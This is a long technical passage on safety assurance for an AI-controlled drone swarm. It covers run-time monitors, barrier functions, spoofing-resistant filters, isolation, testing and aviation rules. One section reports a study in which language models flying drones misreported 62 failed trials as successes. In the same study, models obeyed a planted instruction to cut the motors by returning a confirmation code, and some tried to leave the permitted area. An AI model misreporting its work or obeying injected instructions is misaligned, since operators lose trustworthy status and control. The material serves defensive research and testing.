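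Run-time assurance still requires rigorous engineering, because the monitor, switch and recovery must meet the assurance level that the AI component's job would have required. If several monitors run at once, they must produce one unambiguous choice. A geofence monitor might signal a drone to turn back while a battery monitor signals it to land, so the designer must set the priority beforehand. The designer must also prevent rapid switching between the AI and the recovery, for example by returning control to the AI only once the drone is well inside its limits.

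### How much room a drone needs to stop

A drone can be inside its boundary but already unable to avoid crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore act while recovery is still possible.

Let $v$ be the drone's speed towards the boundary, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts and $a$ the braking rate. The distance it needs is

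$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, that is

$$10\times0.5+\frac{10^2}{2\times4}=5+12.5=17.5\text{ metres}$$

At 20 metres per second, the distance rises to 60 metres, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed. Wind and position error require extra room.

Two drones flying straight at each other at 10 metres per second need 35 metres between them, plus their own width, to avoid colliding if both brake. If drone 4 is compromised and does not brake, it covers 30 metres in the three seconds drone 5 takes to stop. Drone 5 travels 17.5 metres while braking, so they need 47.5 metres between them just for it to stop before the collision. Stopping alone won't prevent a collision if drone 4 keeps coming, so drone 5 also needs a way to move aside.

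Where the monitor runs affects how soon the drone can react. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a geofence monitor that calculates the distance to each side of the fence and estimates the time until a breach. It ran in the ground station, where it could warn the remote pilot. A drone flying at 10 metres per second needs an extra 10 metres of margin for each second that the warning and the pilot's response take. An onboard monitor avoids the radio delay and still works when the link fails.

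### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor lets the AI's commands through until the last safe moment, then replaces them completely. A control barrier function, described earlier as a way to keep drones in radio range of enough neighbours, gradually tightens its limits on the commands as the drone nears the boundary of the safe region.

In its general form, the condition on the command $u$ for a drone in state $x$ is

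$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

where $h$ is again the safety margin and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem of the 1940s that restricted motion only at the edge itself. Their version applies throughout the safe region. It also brings the system back if noise or an inaccurate model pushes it slightly outside.

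For the drone approaching a fence, $h$ can be the distance left over after allowing for stopping. If $D$ is the distance to the fence,

$$h=D-v\tau-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose $\alpha(h)=0.5h$ per second and the drone is flying towards the fence at 10 metres per second. At 37.5 metres from the fence, $h$ is 20 metres and may shrink by 10 metres per second, so the drone may hold its speed. At 27.5 metres, $h$ is 10 metres and may shrink by only 5 metres per second, so a drone still flying at the same speed must brake at about 1.7 metres per second squared. A Simplex monitor would not brake until 17.5 metres, and would then brake at the full rate.

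The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one requested, so a safe command from the AI passes through unchanged. The guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists and the aircraft can carry it out. A barrier based only on distance, for example, could require braking that the motors cannot produce.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such a filter on a modified F-16, covering fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter continuously predicts whether a backup manoeuvre would keep the jet within its limits, and blends in more of that manoeuvre as the margin shrinks. It kept the jet within all the set limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The filter was supervising a human pilot in a single jet, so the tests support the method but don't show that it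 would work on a swarm.

A swarm also needs every drone's filter to work. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones in its model never collide, regardless of the swarm's size or how many drones drop out or join. The proof assumes that new drones appear at a safe distance and that, at every time step, each drone's filter finds a permitted next position and the drone moves there. The second assumption fails if a compromised drone bypasses its filter.

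### When the monitor has a false position

Suppose spoofing makes drone 4 appear 12 metres farther inside the fence than it is. When its monitor calculates 17.5 metres to the fence, the actual distance is 5.5 metres. The monitor triggers braking at the correct calculated distance and the brakes work perfectly, but drone 4 stops 12 metres outside the fence.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that if an attacker can falsify any $q$ measurements, a monitor needs enough independent measurements to tell whether the system is safe after losing any $2q$ of them. For $q=1$, two position sources are too few. If one places the drone inside the fence and the other outside, the monitor cannot tell which is false, so it must interrupt some safe flights or miss some unsafe ones, however much computing power it has. Three sources are enough if each gives a full position,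 because the two true ones agree.

The requirement is weaker if the operator knows beforehand that the attacker cannot influence a particular source. If that source can answer the question by itself, the answer holds even if all the other sources are false. Al-Eryani's examples come from mobile-phone networks, but the argument does not depend on what the sensors measure. The sufficiency proof assumes noise-free measurements, so a drone needs some extra margin.

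A good monitor can still help an attacker. Al-Eryani points out that anyone able to push the system to the trigger threshold controls when the switch happens. The looters who want a street left unsearched could try to drive the drones towards the fence so that the recovery takes them away from the street.

*Secure Safety Filter* limits commands without deciding which sensor is giving false readings. The designer sets the maximum number of sensors that may be under attack. The filter then tests every combination of the remaining sensors against the drone's recent movements and keeps each position that fits. It permits only commands that are safe for all those positions. If one receiver places a drone 30 metres inside the fence and another places it 5 metres inside, and both positions are plausible, the drone must fly as if it had 5 metres left.

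When no command is safe for every plausible position, the drone receives a command to stop moving. Simulations and hardware flights supported the design, but its proof assumes that a safe command always exists, which the paper acknowledges is hard to verify. Holding still also requires a trustworthy estimate of velocity.

Planning for the worst plausible position can work better before the AI chooses an action than afterwards. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested both approaches in the delivery-drone simulation of Zongo and colleagues, with about 65 drones per run and the same 60-metre position errors and 100-metre limit for near-collisions. Both approaches calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the received positions. One used a barrier condition to correct the learned policy's action,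 which made almost no difference. The other gave the policy this situation as its input and reduced near-collisions by 90 per cent.

Zongo and Wei conclude that a policy with learned safety behaviour should be left to make the decisions. This result may partly reflect the drones' limited choices, because they could not turn or stop and could only change speed by about 2.6 metres per second each second. Two drones that appeared 200 metres apart along one axis might really have been 80 metres apart, too close for a small speed change to restore the separation. Correcting the input does not guarantee safety, because the learned policy must still respond well. A swarm can use corrected inputs for normal flight and also have a separate hard limit beneath the policy.

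### Ten drones returning at once

A drone flying alone commonly recovers from a problem by returning to its take-off point. In a swarm, a single cause such as jamming or a software fault may trigger this return on all ten drones within seconds. They then risk colliding as they fly towards the same place, possibly with poor position data, although the recovery was meant to remove that risk.

The US defence research agency DARPA had a version of this problem in its OFFSET programme, which launched large swarms from small areas. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) found that sending each vehicle back to its own launch spot when it finished its task or ran low on power contributed to blockages and congestion. Separate landing spots are therefore not enough to prevent congestion if the drones' routes cross.

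Drones use battery power while they wait to land. If one landing place can take a drone every 30 seconds, the tenth drone lands four and a half minutes after the first. Each drone's reserve must cover its wait as well as the flight home. Naveed and colleagues describe a scheduler for drones that share one charging station. When two planned arrivals are too close together, it brings some drones back earlier. They tested it with three real drones.

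Before a drone accepts a new plan, the planner also adds a backup route to the end and checks that the whole path is safe. If the check fails, the drone continues on the last plan that passed, which already ends in a safe place. In the energy version, the backup route must reach the charger before the battery runs out.

The flood swarm should have several landing places, a separate return height for each drone and a landing order that puts the drones with the least battery charge first. When satellite positions are suspect, the drones need another option, such as slowing down and spreading out using measured distances. The operator should simulate all ten recoveries starting together, because ten successful single-drone tests would not reveal a traffic jam.

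### DroneServer

Ramos Silva and Burke applied the idea of run-time assurance to language models in DroneServer, software that lets a model fly a drone by calling functions. In the December 2026 version of their study, they treat the model as an untrusted commander. The server checks every command for permission, altitude, speed and destination before it reaches the autopilot. If the checks themselves produce an error, the server blocks the command. Landing and returning to the launch point remain available even when the server has restricted other commands.

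| Test | Simulated aircraft | Real aircraft in netted cages |
|---|---|---|
| Scored trials | 1,010 | 27 |
| Failed trials | 122 | 2 |
| Commands to leave the permitted area | In 110 trials, models declined 48 times and the server blocked the other 62 | The server refused five commands in flight |
| Planted instruction to cut the motors | One model obeyed in all ten of its trials; another obeyed once | In the only trial, the model refused |
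| Motor cut by a safety pilot's radio switch | Not applicable | Worked on both aircraft |

The 110 boundary trials show that a model cannot be relied on alone to keep an aircraft inside its permitted area. In more than half of them, the model issued a command that would have taken the aircraft out of that area. Simulated aircraft left the area in 9 of 30 trials with an older server that had no fence of its own, and in none with DroneServer.

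The boundary test was easy, however, because the mission named a point 50 kilometres away. It shows that the server rejects a forbidden destination, but not whether a fast drone can stop in time near the fence. The fence is also two-dimensional, and its check relies on correct telemetry. DroneServer differs from ASTM F3269 because Ramos Silva and Burke did not develop its monitor to a formal assurance level, and because the monitor mostly refuses commands instead of switching to a recovery function.

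Models were unreliable at assessing their own flights, reporting 62 of the 124 failed trials to the operator as successes. In 5 of the 62, the server had wrongly reported completion. In 23, the server's message was true but easy to misread, such as "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the drone had not yet moved. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the claim. One model reported its mission complete while giving a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. An operator should therefore get the mission's status from software that tracks the aircraft and its tasks.

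The confirmation step failed because it depended on the model. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server required the model to return a one-time code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted instructions in the model's input to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server rejected every invented code and blocked the climb. But Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off read the genuine code, returned it and cut the motors in all ten trials. With reasoning switched on, it refused every time. A 235-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model also returned the code in other simulated trials, so size alone did not protect against the attack.

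In the ten Grok trials, the simulated aircraft was on the ground with its motors already disarmed, so nothing crashed. The weakness would still matter in flight, because the code proved only that the model had read the server's message. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend, but have not built, a confirmation that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button the operator presses.

### Isolation beneath the AI

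A monitor can stop only the commands that pass through it. Ramos Silva and Burke note that a command from another program using the same drone protocol would bypass DroneServer's checks. The software and hardware beneath the AI must block commands that bypass the monitor.

The clearest separation uses two computers. Naveed and colleagues' research quadcopter plans its route on a powerful onboard computer and runs basic flight control on a separate board, connected by a serial link. If the planning computer crashes, the flight controller can keep the aircraft level. The separation protects much less if the planning computer can also change the controller's safety settings or install new firmware over the same link.

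Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. The person detector needs camera images and somewhere to write its sightings, but it doesn't need the swarm's keys, the geofence settings or the motor controls. With these limits, an attacker who takes over the detector can still report false sightings but can't use it to switch off the geofence.

When programs share a processor, the operating system's kernel has to keep them apart. The kernel is the core program that controls access to memory and devices. In a large kernel, a mistake in a camera driver can expose the whole computer. The seL4 kernel has roughly ten thousand lines of code, few enough to verify by mathematical proof. Most drivers run outside it as ordinary programs with limited rights. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute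 in Abu Dhabi, suggests seL4 as a base for secure swarms.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tested this approach on aircraft. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 for the separation. On the helicopter, a red team began with control of the partition that handled the camera. The attackers could crash that partition but could not reach the flight controls. The work did not involve modern AI components, but an attacker who compromised an image detector would start from a similar position.

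The proofs behind seL4 show that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires in every case, which ordinary testing cannot show. For some processors, they also show that one program cannot read or change another's memory without permission. The proofs assume that the processor works as described, that the start-up code is correct and that devices cannot write to memory they should not reach. They do not cover the autopilot, the detector or the geofence running on top of the kernel. Even a perfect kernel will let the detector access the motors if a designer grants that access by mistake, and it will pass along a false sighting sent through a permitted channel.

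Some designers want to enforce the last limit in hardware. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes an analogue circuit board between the flight controller and the motors. Separate circuits limit thrust, tilt and closeness to obstacles, and any one of them can intervene. Malware in the autopilot could not reprogram such a circuit. But the circuit has no information about the mission, and reducing thrust at the wrong moment can make a quadcopter fall.

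False interventions also become more likely as the number of circuits grows. If each drone had five circuits and each circuit intervened wrongly once in 1,000 flights, a ten-drone swarm would have at least one false intervention in about one flight in 20, assuming the errors are independent. The proposal illustrates its architecture with a military surveillance scenario but includes no measurements of these rates.

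*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026), by the same team, proposes using a programmable chip to coordinate drones. The chip would reject expired messages, wait for the required drones to respond and block an action until a human had authorised it. The AI would still interpret the situation in software but could not skip these steps. The proposal is still a concept, with no complete prototype or performance measurements. The chip would also need a way to change its rules when drones join or leave, which the paper lists as an open problem.

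### What one operator can decide in time

ASTM F3269 allows a human to act as the recovery function, and Ramos Silva and Burke relied on a safety pilot for each caged flight. With ten drones, collision avoidance has to be automatic because an operator would have too little time to react. If two drones 100 metres apart fly towards each other at 10 metres per second each, they reach the 35-metre limit in 3.25 seconds. In that time, the operator would have to notice the right pair among the ten, understand the danger and send a command.

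Even choosing search cells can overload an operator. If each drone searches 20 cells on a 25-minute charge, it needs a new cell every 75 seconds. Ten drones together need one every 7.5 seconds, which leaves the operator little time to look at the images. It makes more sense for the operator to approve the search area and rules once, and for a simple program to reject any task outside them. The operator can then concentrate on rare, serious decisions, such as sending a boat, landing near people or excluding a drone.

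TII describes humans as "on the loop" when they supervise the swarm without taking part in every action. The operator has real authority only if the information is reliable and the swarm can safely wait for an answer. If a drone needs approval to land on a roof, it should hover at a safe distance and show the operator the original image, its battery level and the time left to decide. If that time runs out, it should take the safer option instead of treating silence as approval. EASA, the European aviation regulator, gives one operator supervising a fleet as an example of a draft category of highly automated flight. In that category, as Ramos Silva and Burke describe it, an independent system would restrict the AI when necessary and alert the operator. DroneServer restricts the model but doesn't raise an alert.

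The number of drones one operator can supervise depends on how often the drones need a decision and how long each decision takes. If ten drones each request one decision every five minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds, the operator is busy for two-thirds of the time. A problem that makes all ten send requests at once would create a queue of more than three minutes. Workload tests should therefore include such a problem as well as a normal search.

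### When the link is lost

Without a link, the operator can't approve a new action or withdraw an old approval, so the drones must follow rules set before take-off. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* describes a design in which vehicles that lose contact return to safe local behaviour and wait for an updated mission before resuming wider activity. Each instruction also has an expiry time, so an old approval doesn't stay valid indefinitely.

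A short loss of connection should not necessarily end the search. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, the server held the flight plan and completed a 37.8-minute survey even though the script that had started it was disconnected for four minutes. The server stayed connected to the aircraft, so the simulation did not test a failure of the drone's radio link. To continue the search through such a failure, the drone has to store the plan and the limits onboard.

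A separated drone may also try to rejoin the others. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) simulated a drone that scans in different directions, returns to the operating area and reconnects with its swarm. A way to handle uncertainty about whether the lost drone is in an unsafe area is still being developed. A spoofed drone would have that uncertainty, so it should not search for the swarm by flying towards a position it can no longer rely on.

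For the flood search, a drone that loses the link could finish its current cell but accept no new tasks from the planner. If contact has not returned by then, it would go to its assigned landing place. Its battery limit would override this schedule. The return times should differ between drones, or one jammer could send all ten home at once. Finishing the cell also helps security, because if drones went home as soon as they lost the link, the looters could keep their street unsearched by jamming the radio.

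## Testing the swarm and judging it fit to fly

A rule such as "finish the current cell, then land" can seem sound when written down but fail in flight, so it and every other defence need testing before the ten drones fly over people. Testing should begin with single components, where a failure only causes delay, and add more of the real system at each stage.

| Stage | Example for the flood swarm | What it can miss |
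|---|---|---|
| Component | Person detector on images from flights it has not seen | How one error changes the next image or another drone's path |
| Closed-loop simulation | Ten simulated drones, one with a false position | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as gusts or radio echoes |
| Real autopilot software | The same missions, with ArduPilot or PX4 flying simulated aircraft | Slow processors, loose connectors, weak radios |
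| Real hardware on the ground | The drones' own computers and radios, fed with simulated sensor data | Vibration, wind, moving antennas |
| Restricted flight | Two drones, then ten, in a cage or over empty ground | Rare conditions, full speed, the layout of a real town |
| Independent red team | Authorised outsiders attack the complete swarm | Whatever they lacked the time, access or permission to try |

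Ramos Silva and Burke tested DroneServer, their software for flying drones with language models, at several of these levels. They ran 937 tests of single functions, 116 tests of the server with simulated autopilots and 29 attack and misuse cases, as well as the simulated and caged flights. In 13 of the simulated PX4 flights, the server accepted a flight plan and reported that the mission had started, but did not fly it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of the 13, so a test of the model alone would have passed them. On the same mission, five models succeeded in every ArduPilot trial, but with PX4 only three did so and three others failed every time. Changing a swarm's autopilot therefore means repeating these tests.

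The tests also found faults in the safety checks, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence. But Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all 29 attack cases themselves. People who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, so the last stage needs outsiders.

Closed-loop tests matter most for components that steer the drone, as the FlyTrap umbrella showed. Tests on the real hardware matter for timing. A safety check might take 5 milliseconds on a desktop computer but 200 on a drone that is also running its person detector. At 10 metres per second, the drone would travel 2 metres before the check finished.

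A perfect record in caged flight at low speed is weak evidence that a drone will stay inside its geofence at higher speeds. Ramos Silva and Burke capped their caged aircraft at 2 metres per second. With the reaction delay and braking rate used earlier for the geofence, a drone needs 1.5 metres to stop from that speed and 17.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second.

### Real interference

In June 2025, the US Defense Innovation Unit tested two companies' long-range military drones in Alaska while jamming their signals. It had chosen the companies to build drones that could navigate and find a target despite interference. Defense News, which sent a reporter, found that neither drone performed well under jamming. One had a navigation system that did not depend on satellites, but the drone repeatedly failed to find its target and eventually hit a hill.

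Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to name a cause because jamming and software bugs interact in complex ways. The trials lasted four days and involved single drones, so they don't measure how often swarms fail. They show that a design meant to resist jamming can still fail under jamming, and that testers may not be able to tell why a flight failed.

The flood swarm's developer should fly the drones along the same route on the same day, first without interference and then with it. Each drone should record its raw receiver data, position estimates and software state against a common clock, and a separate instrument should record the interference. If a drone drifts off course, the developer will be able to tell from the records whether the receiver, the estimator or the planner went wrong first.

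### What to record

The most basic measure is mission loss, the share of the work that an attack prevents. If $M_0$ is the number of cells the swarm searches correctly without an attack and $M_{\text a}$ the number with one, the loss is

$$\frac{M_0-M_{\text a}}{M_0}$$

A swarm that searches 190 cells normally and 152 under attack has lost 20 per cent of its coverage. But if the looters hide only their own four cells, the swarm still searches 186 and loses about 2 per cent, even though the looters got everything they wanted. Testers should therefore also record whether the attacker achieved its aim.

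The smallest separation is the shortest distance between any two drones, or between a drone and an obstacle, at any moment of the flight. Testers must measure it with a system that the attack does not affect, such as ground tracking, because spoofed drones may report a safe distance as they collide. The system must also take readings often enough to capture the closest approach. If it takes readings at 5 hertz, two drones approaching each other at a combined 20 metres per second get 4 metres closer between readings, so the record could miss the smallest separation.

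The detection rate should be calculated per attack, and an alarm that comes after the collision should count as a miss. False alarms are easier to judge per flying hour than per check, because the operator deals with them by the hour. Tests should also measure mission loss, which neither rate captures. In the tests by Homaei and colleagues, one check caught every altered report but increased the losses.

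Recovery time is the time from the end of the attack until the swarm returns to its normal range and stays there. Testers need to count separately the runs in which the swarm never recovers. If the swarm recovers in 20 seconds in eight of ten runs and never recovers in the other two, averaging only the eight makes it look far more dependable than it is.

Finally, testers should measure how much the defence degrades the swarm's performance when nobody attacks. Homaei and colleagues' five-layer defence raised normal losses by about 3 per cent, which most operators would accept. A person detector that resists printed patches but misses people in blurred images might be a worse choice for a fast search than the one it replaces.

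Testers must set the limits for passing and the rule for repeating runs before the first run. If a swarm has an 80 per cent chance of passing each trial, and testers repeat only the failures and count a pass on either attempt, the expected pass rate rises to 96 per cent without any improvement in the swarm. Ramos Silva and Burke warn of this effect in their own results, because they repeated failed flights after repairing the server but did not replace passed ones. When they repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, as an unscored check, only 14 passed again.

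### An attacker who knows the defence

A test with an old attack mostly shows whether the defence can detect that attack. PercepGuard, one of the checks on camera tracking described earlier, detected most of the original umbrella attacks but very few of those designed to evade it. An operator should plan for the lower detection rate.

The swarm's security should not depend on secrecy, because someone who recovers a lost drone may be able to extract its alarm limits and model files. The test team should therefore receive the design documents, code and alarm limits, and practise on a copy of the swarm. It should attack all the checks together, since a change that evades one may set off another. The report should state how long the team had and how many attempts it made, because a team with more time may break a defence that withstood a short test.

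The team can check how well it searched for attacks by comparing the damage done by an attacker who knows the defence with the damage done by one who doesn't. The informed attacker can always use the uninformed attacker's method, so it should do at least as much damage. If it does less, the search for a better attack probably failed, and the test reveals little about the defence.

It is also worthwhile to test the swarm against attackers who know different amounts about it. If outsiders cause a mission loss of 5 per cent and fully informed attackers cause 40 per cent, the swarm's security depends heavily on secrecy. In that case, if a drone goes missing, the operator should ground the swarm until the developer has changed whatever the lost drone could reveal.

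### What 62 successes prove

DroneServer refused the forbidden command in all 62 trials in which a model tried to leave the permitted area. If the server really failed with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of 62 successes in a row would be $(1-p)^{62}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/62}\approx0.047$$

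A server that failed 4.7 per cent of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing every trial. For larger numbers of trials, $n$, this upper limit on the failure rate is well approximated by $3/n$. The next table also shows how much a single failure changes the limit.

| Trials | Highest plausible failure rate, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate, one failure |
|---|---|---|
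| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 62 | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The first row applies to the real aircraft, on which the server refused five commands in flight.

These limits assume independent trials under the same conditions as later use. All 62 commands came from a mission that named a point 50 kilometres away, and the server's check follows fixed rules. Another thousand commands to the same point would lower the calculated limit but would not test a point 2 metres outside the fence.

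If ten drones fly together 30 times, a cautious tester counts 30 trials of the swarm, because the drones in each flight share their software, weather and operator. Thirty trials support an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate. Counting each drone separately would give 300 trials and a misleading limit of 1 per cent.

The calculation also does not account for an attacker who chooses the conditions. If a detector fails on one roof in a thousand, random testing gives a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but looters who can find that roof will make it fail every time. Random trials suit ordinary faults such as gusts and lost messages, but testers need a directed search like SwarmFuzz for attacks.

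### SABER

DARPA's SABER programme is the largest public plan for testing AI on vehicles against attack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that the programme is needed because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so their results may not carry over to the field. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks to systems already in use remain largely unknown.

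In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, says earlier work focused too much on the model. An attacker may instead target the system's surroundings, its sensors, its data links or the software that runs the model. SABER's red team will therefore combine physical objects, misleading inputs, network intrusion and radio interference. The programme's hypothesis is that a team with these tools can assess a system better than one without them.

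*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two nine-month exercises planned within a 24-month programme. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its missions. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the first sets the baseline.

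The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the attack's time and cost on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. The goal is an $R$ 40 per cent above the baseline by the fourth experiment.

With invented weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, $P=0.6$ and $T=C=0.4$ give $R=2$. A stronger attack that lowers $P$ to 0.4 raises $R$ to 2.5, but so does an attack that leaves $P$ at 0.6 and halves $T$ and $C$. The swarm's operator needs to distinguish these cases because the stronger attack does more damage, while more people could carry out the one that takes less time and money. The slides also use mission failure rate to measure the drone's performance under attack, but $P$ would then rise as the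 attack succeeded, so the calculation has to use the success rate.

Several of SABER's choices would suit a civil test. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will work with four levels of access, from full knowledge to almost none, and the exercises will examine how hard its attacks are to notice. The team must also deal with several sensors at once, unlike in laboratory attacks on a single camera.

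The programme leaves out much of the flood swarm, according to the same document. Under its terms, participants are to assume that the vehicles operate independently rather than as a swarm, and that the drone carries small recognition models and no generative AI. Improving the systems' defences is out of scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers. DARPA must approve any publication in advance, and the exercises require security clearances, so detailed results may never become public.

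No results from SABER's exercises appear to have been published by December 2026. In February, Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported the latest public step, a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. If the 24 months began with that contract, the drone exercise would start in spring 2027, after the four months of preparation and the ground-vehicle exercise. For now, SABER offers a test plan to learn from but no evidence about how well any attack or defence works.

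### From test results to an assurance case

An assurance case sets out why a swarm is safe enough to fly, which a collection of passed tests does not do. It contains a claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind each step and the assumptions that must hold.

Suppose the claim is that one drone with a false position will not push a neighbour into a building. The argument might run as follows, with invented figures.

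1. The monitor detects a drift of 20 centimetres per second within 30 seconds, so the false position is at most 6 metres out when the alarm sounds. The evidence is a set of simulated attacks on the real autopilot software.
2. An error of 6 metres moves a neighbour at most 3 metres off its path. The evidence is a directed search through simulated missions.
3. The planned routes stay at least 8 metres from every building. The evidence is a check of each route against a current map.

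This leaves 5 metres for wind and ordinary position errors. Each step may have excellent evidence, but a reviewer should ask what happens if the drift is slower. The monitor that Park and Yoo tested caught a drift of half a centimetre per second in only one run in ten. Over a 25-minute flight, that drift grows to 7.5 metres, more than the second step allows. No single test failed, so the reviewer can find this gap only by comparing the results. The developer then has to add an independent position source, show that a larger error is harmless or keep flights under 20 minutes.

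In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions an authority could ask a developer. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, how the developer selected and protected the training data, and how the operator will notice cyber threats after deployment. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so the case for the flood swarm should include results from the operator workload tests described earlier.

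Regulators leave much of the method to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes to meet them. The paper therefore proposes its own steps, starting with a description of how and where the system will operate.

### Aviation standards for AI

As Ramos Silva and Burke note, no published aviation standard yet sets out how to assure AI. The first will probably be ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the two bodies expected to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In December 2026, the working group's page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December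 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

Its first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not change in service. That could include the person detector, but it would exclude a coordination policy trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

EASA's guidance is broader but also unfinished. EASA (2026) released Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI as a proposal in June and took comments until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, it treats a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component because the user cannot control its design. Such a model may reach only level D, the lowest assurance level that carries any objectives, and may not contribute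 to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. A language-model planner could then suggest which cell to search, but the argument that the drones will stay away from people would have to rest entirely on other components.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposal, mentions "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on the system. The flood swarm's planner could do this by proposing tasks during real searches while a simple scheduler assigns them. The operator would learn how the planner handles real reports, but its choices would not yet affect what the drones see next.

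EASA has also begun turning its guidance into rules, and published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal does not permit learning during certified operations, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would train offline, release updates through a documented process and keep monitoring the system in service. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular fields of aviation.

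### Security rules that apply to drones

For certified aircraft, the ED-202 and DO-326 series of standards already describe a security process that runs alongside the safety assessment. They mainly cover unauthorised electronic access, so a misleading pattern on a roof is largely outside their scope. EUROCAE is drafting a report on information security for AI in aviation, also with a target date of 31 December 2026.

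Most small drones never go through that kind of certification. In Europe, an operator whose flights carry more than low risk usually applies for permission with a risk assessment called SORA. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) describes it as a method for setting the amount of evidence an operation needs in proportion to its risk. The ten drones would need stronger evidence to fly over an occupied town than over empty fields, even with the same software.

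The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must design these products securely, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period and report actively exploited ones within 24 hours of learning of them. Under the text adopted in 2024, the reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and most of the others from 11 December 2027. The Act exempts products certified under the EU's main aviation safety law, but it can cover a small drone without such a certificate. A buyer can ask the manufacturer now how long it will supply security updates.

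In the United States, a planned rule called Part 108 would allow routine flight beyond the operator's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response, inspection and logistics among the uses it could allow. The version proposed in 2025 contained cybersecurity requirements, but *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 8 December that the final rule was still under federal review five months after its submission. The rule therefore imposes no duties yet. Existing rules still require commercial operators to get a waiver or other approval to fly small drones out of sight, and limit each pilot to one drone at a time unless the regulator agrees otherwise.

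### Acceptance checklist

Since no standard yet covers the whole swarm, the operator needs its own acceptance criteria. Someone who did not build the swarm should check the evidence, and any entry in the last column should be enough to ground the drones.

| Item | Evidence needed | What should stop the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Current list of AI components, their inputs and outputs, and who could reach them | A component or data link that is not on the list |
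| Software and models | Signed files, with the same approved versions on all ten drones | A failed attestation or an unexplained difference between drones |
| Keys | One identity per drone and a successful test of withdrawing it | A missing drone whose keys still work |
| Position | Tests with sudden and slow spoofing, and lawful tests with real interference | Position sources that disagree before take-off, or no independent source |
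| Person detector | Missed and false sightings on local aerial images, with and without informed attacks | Light, height or terrain outside the tested range |
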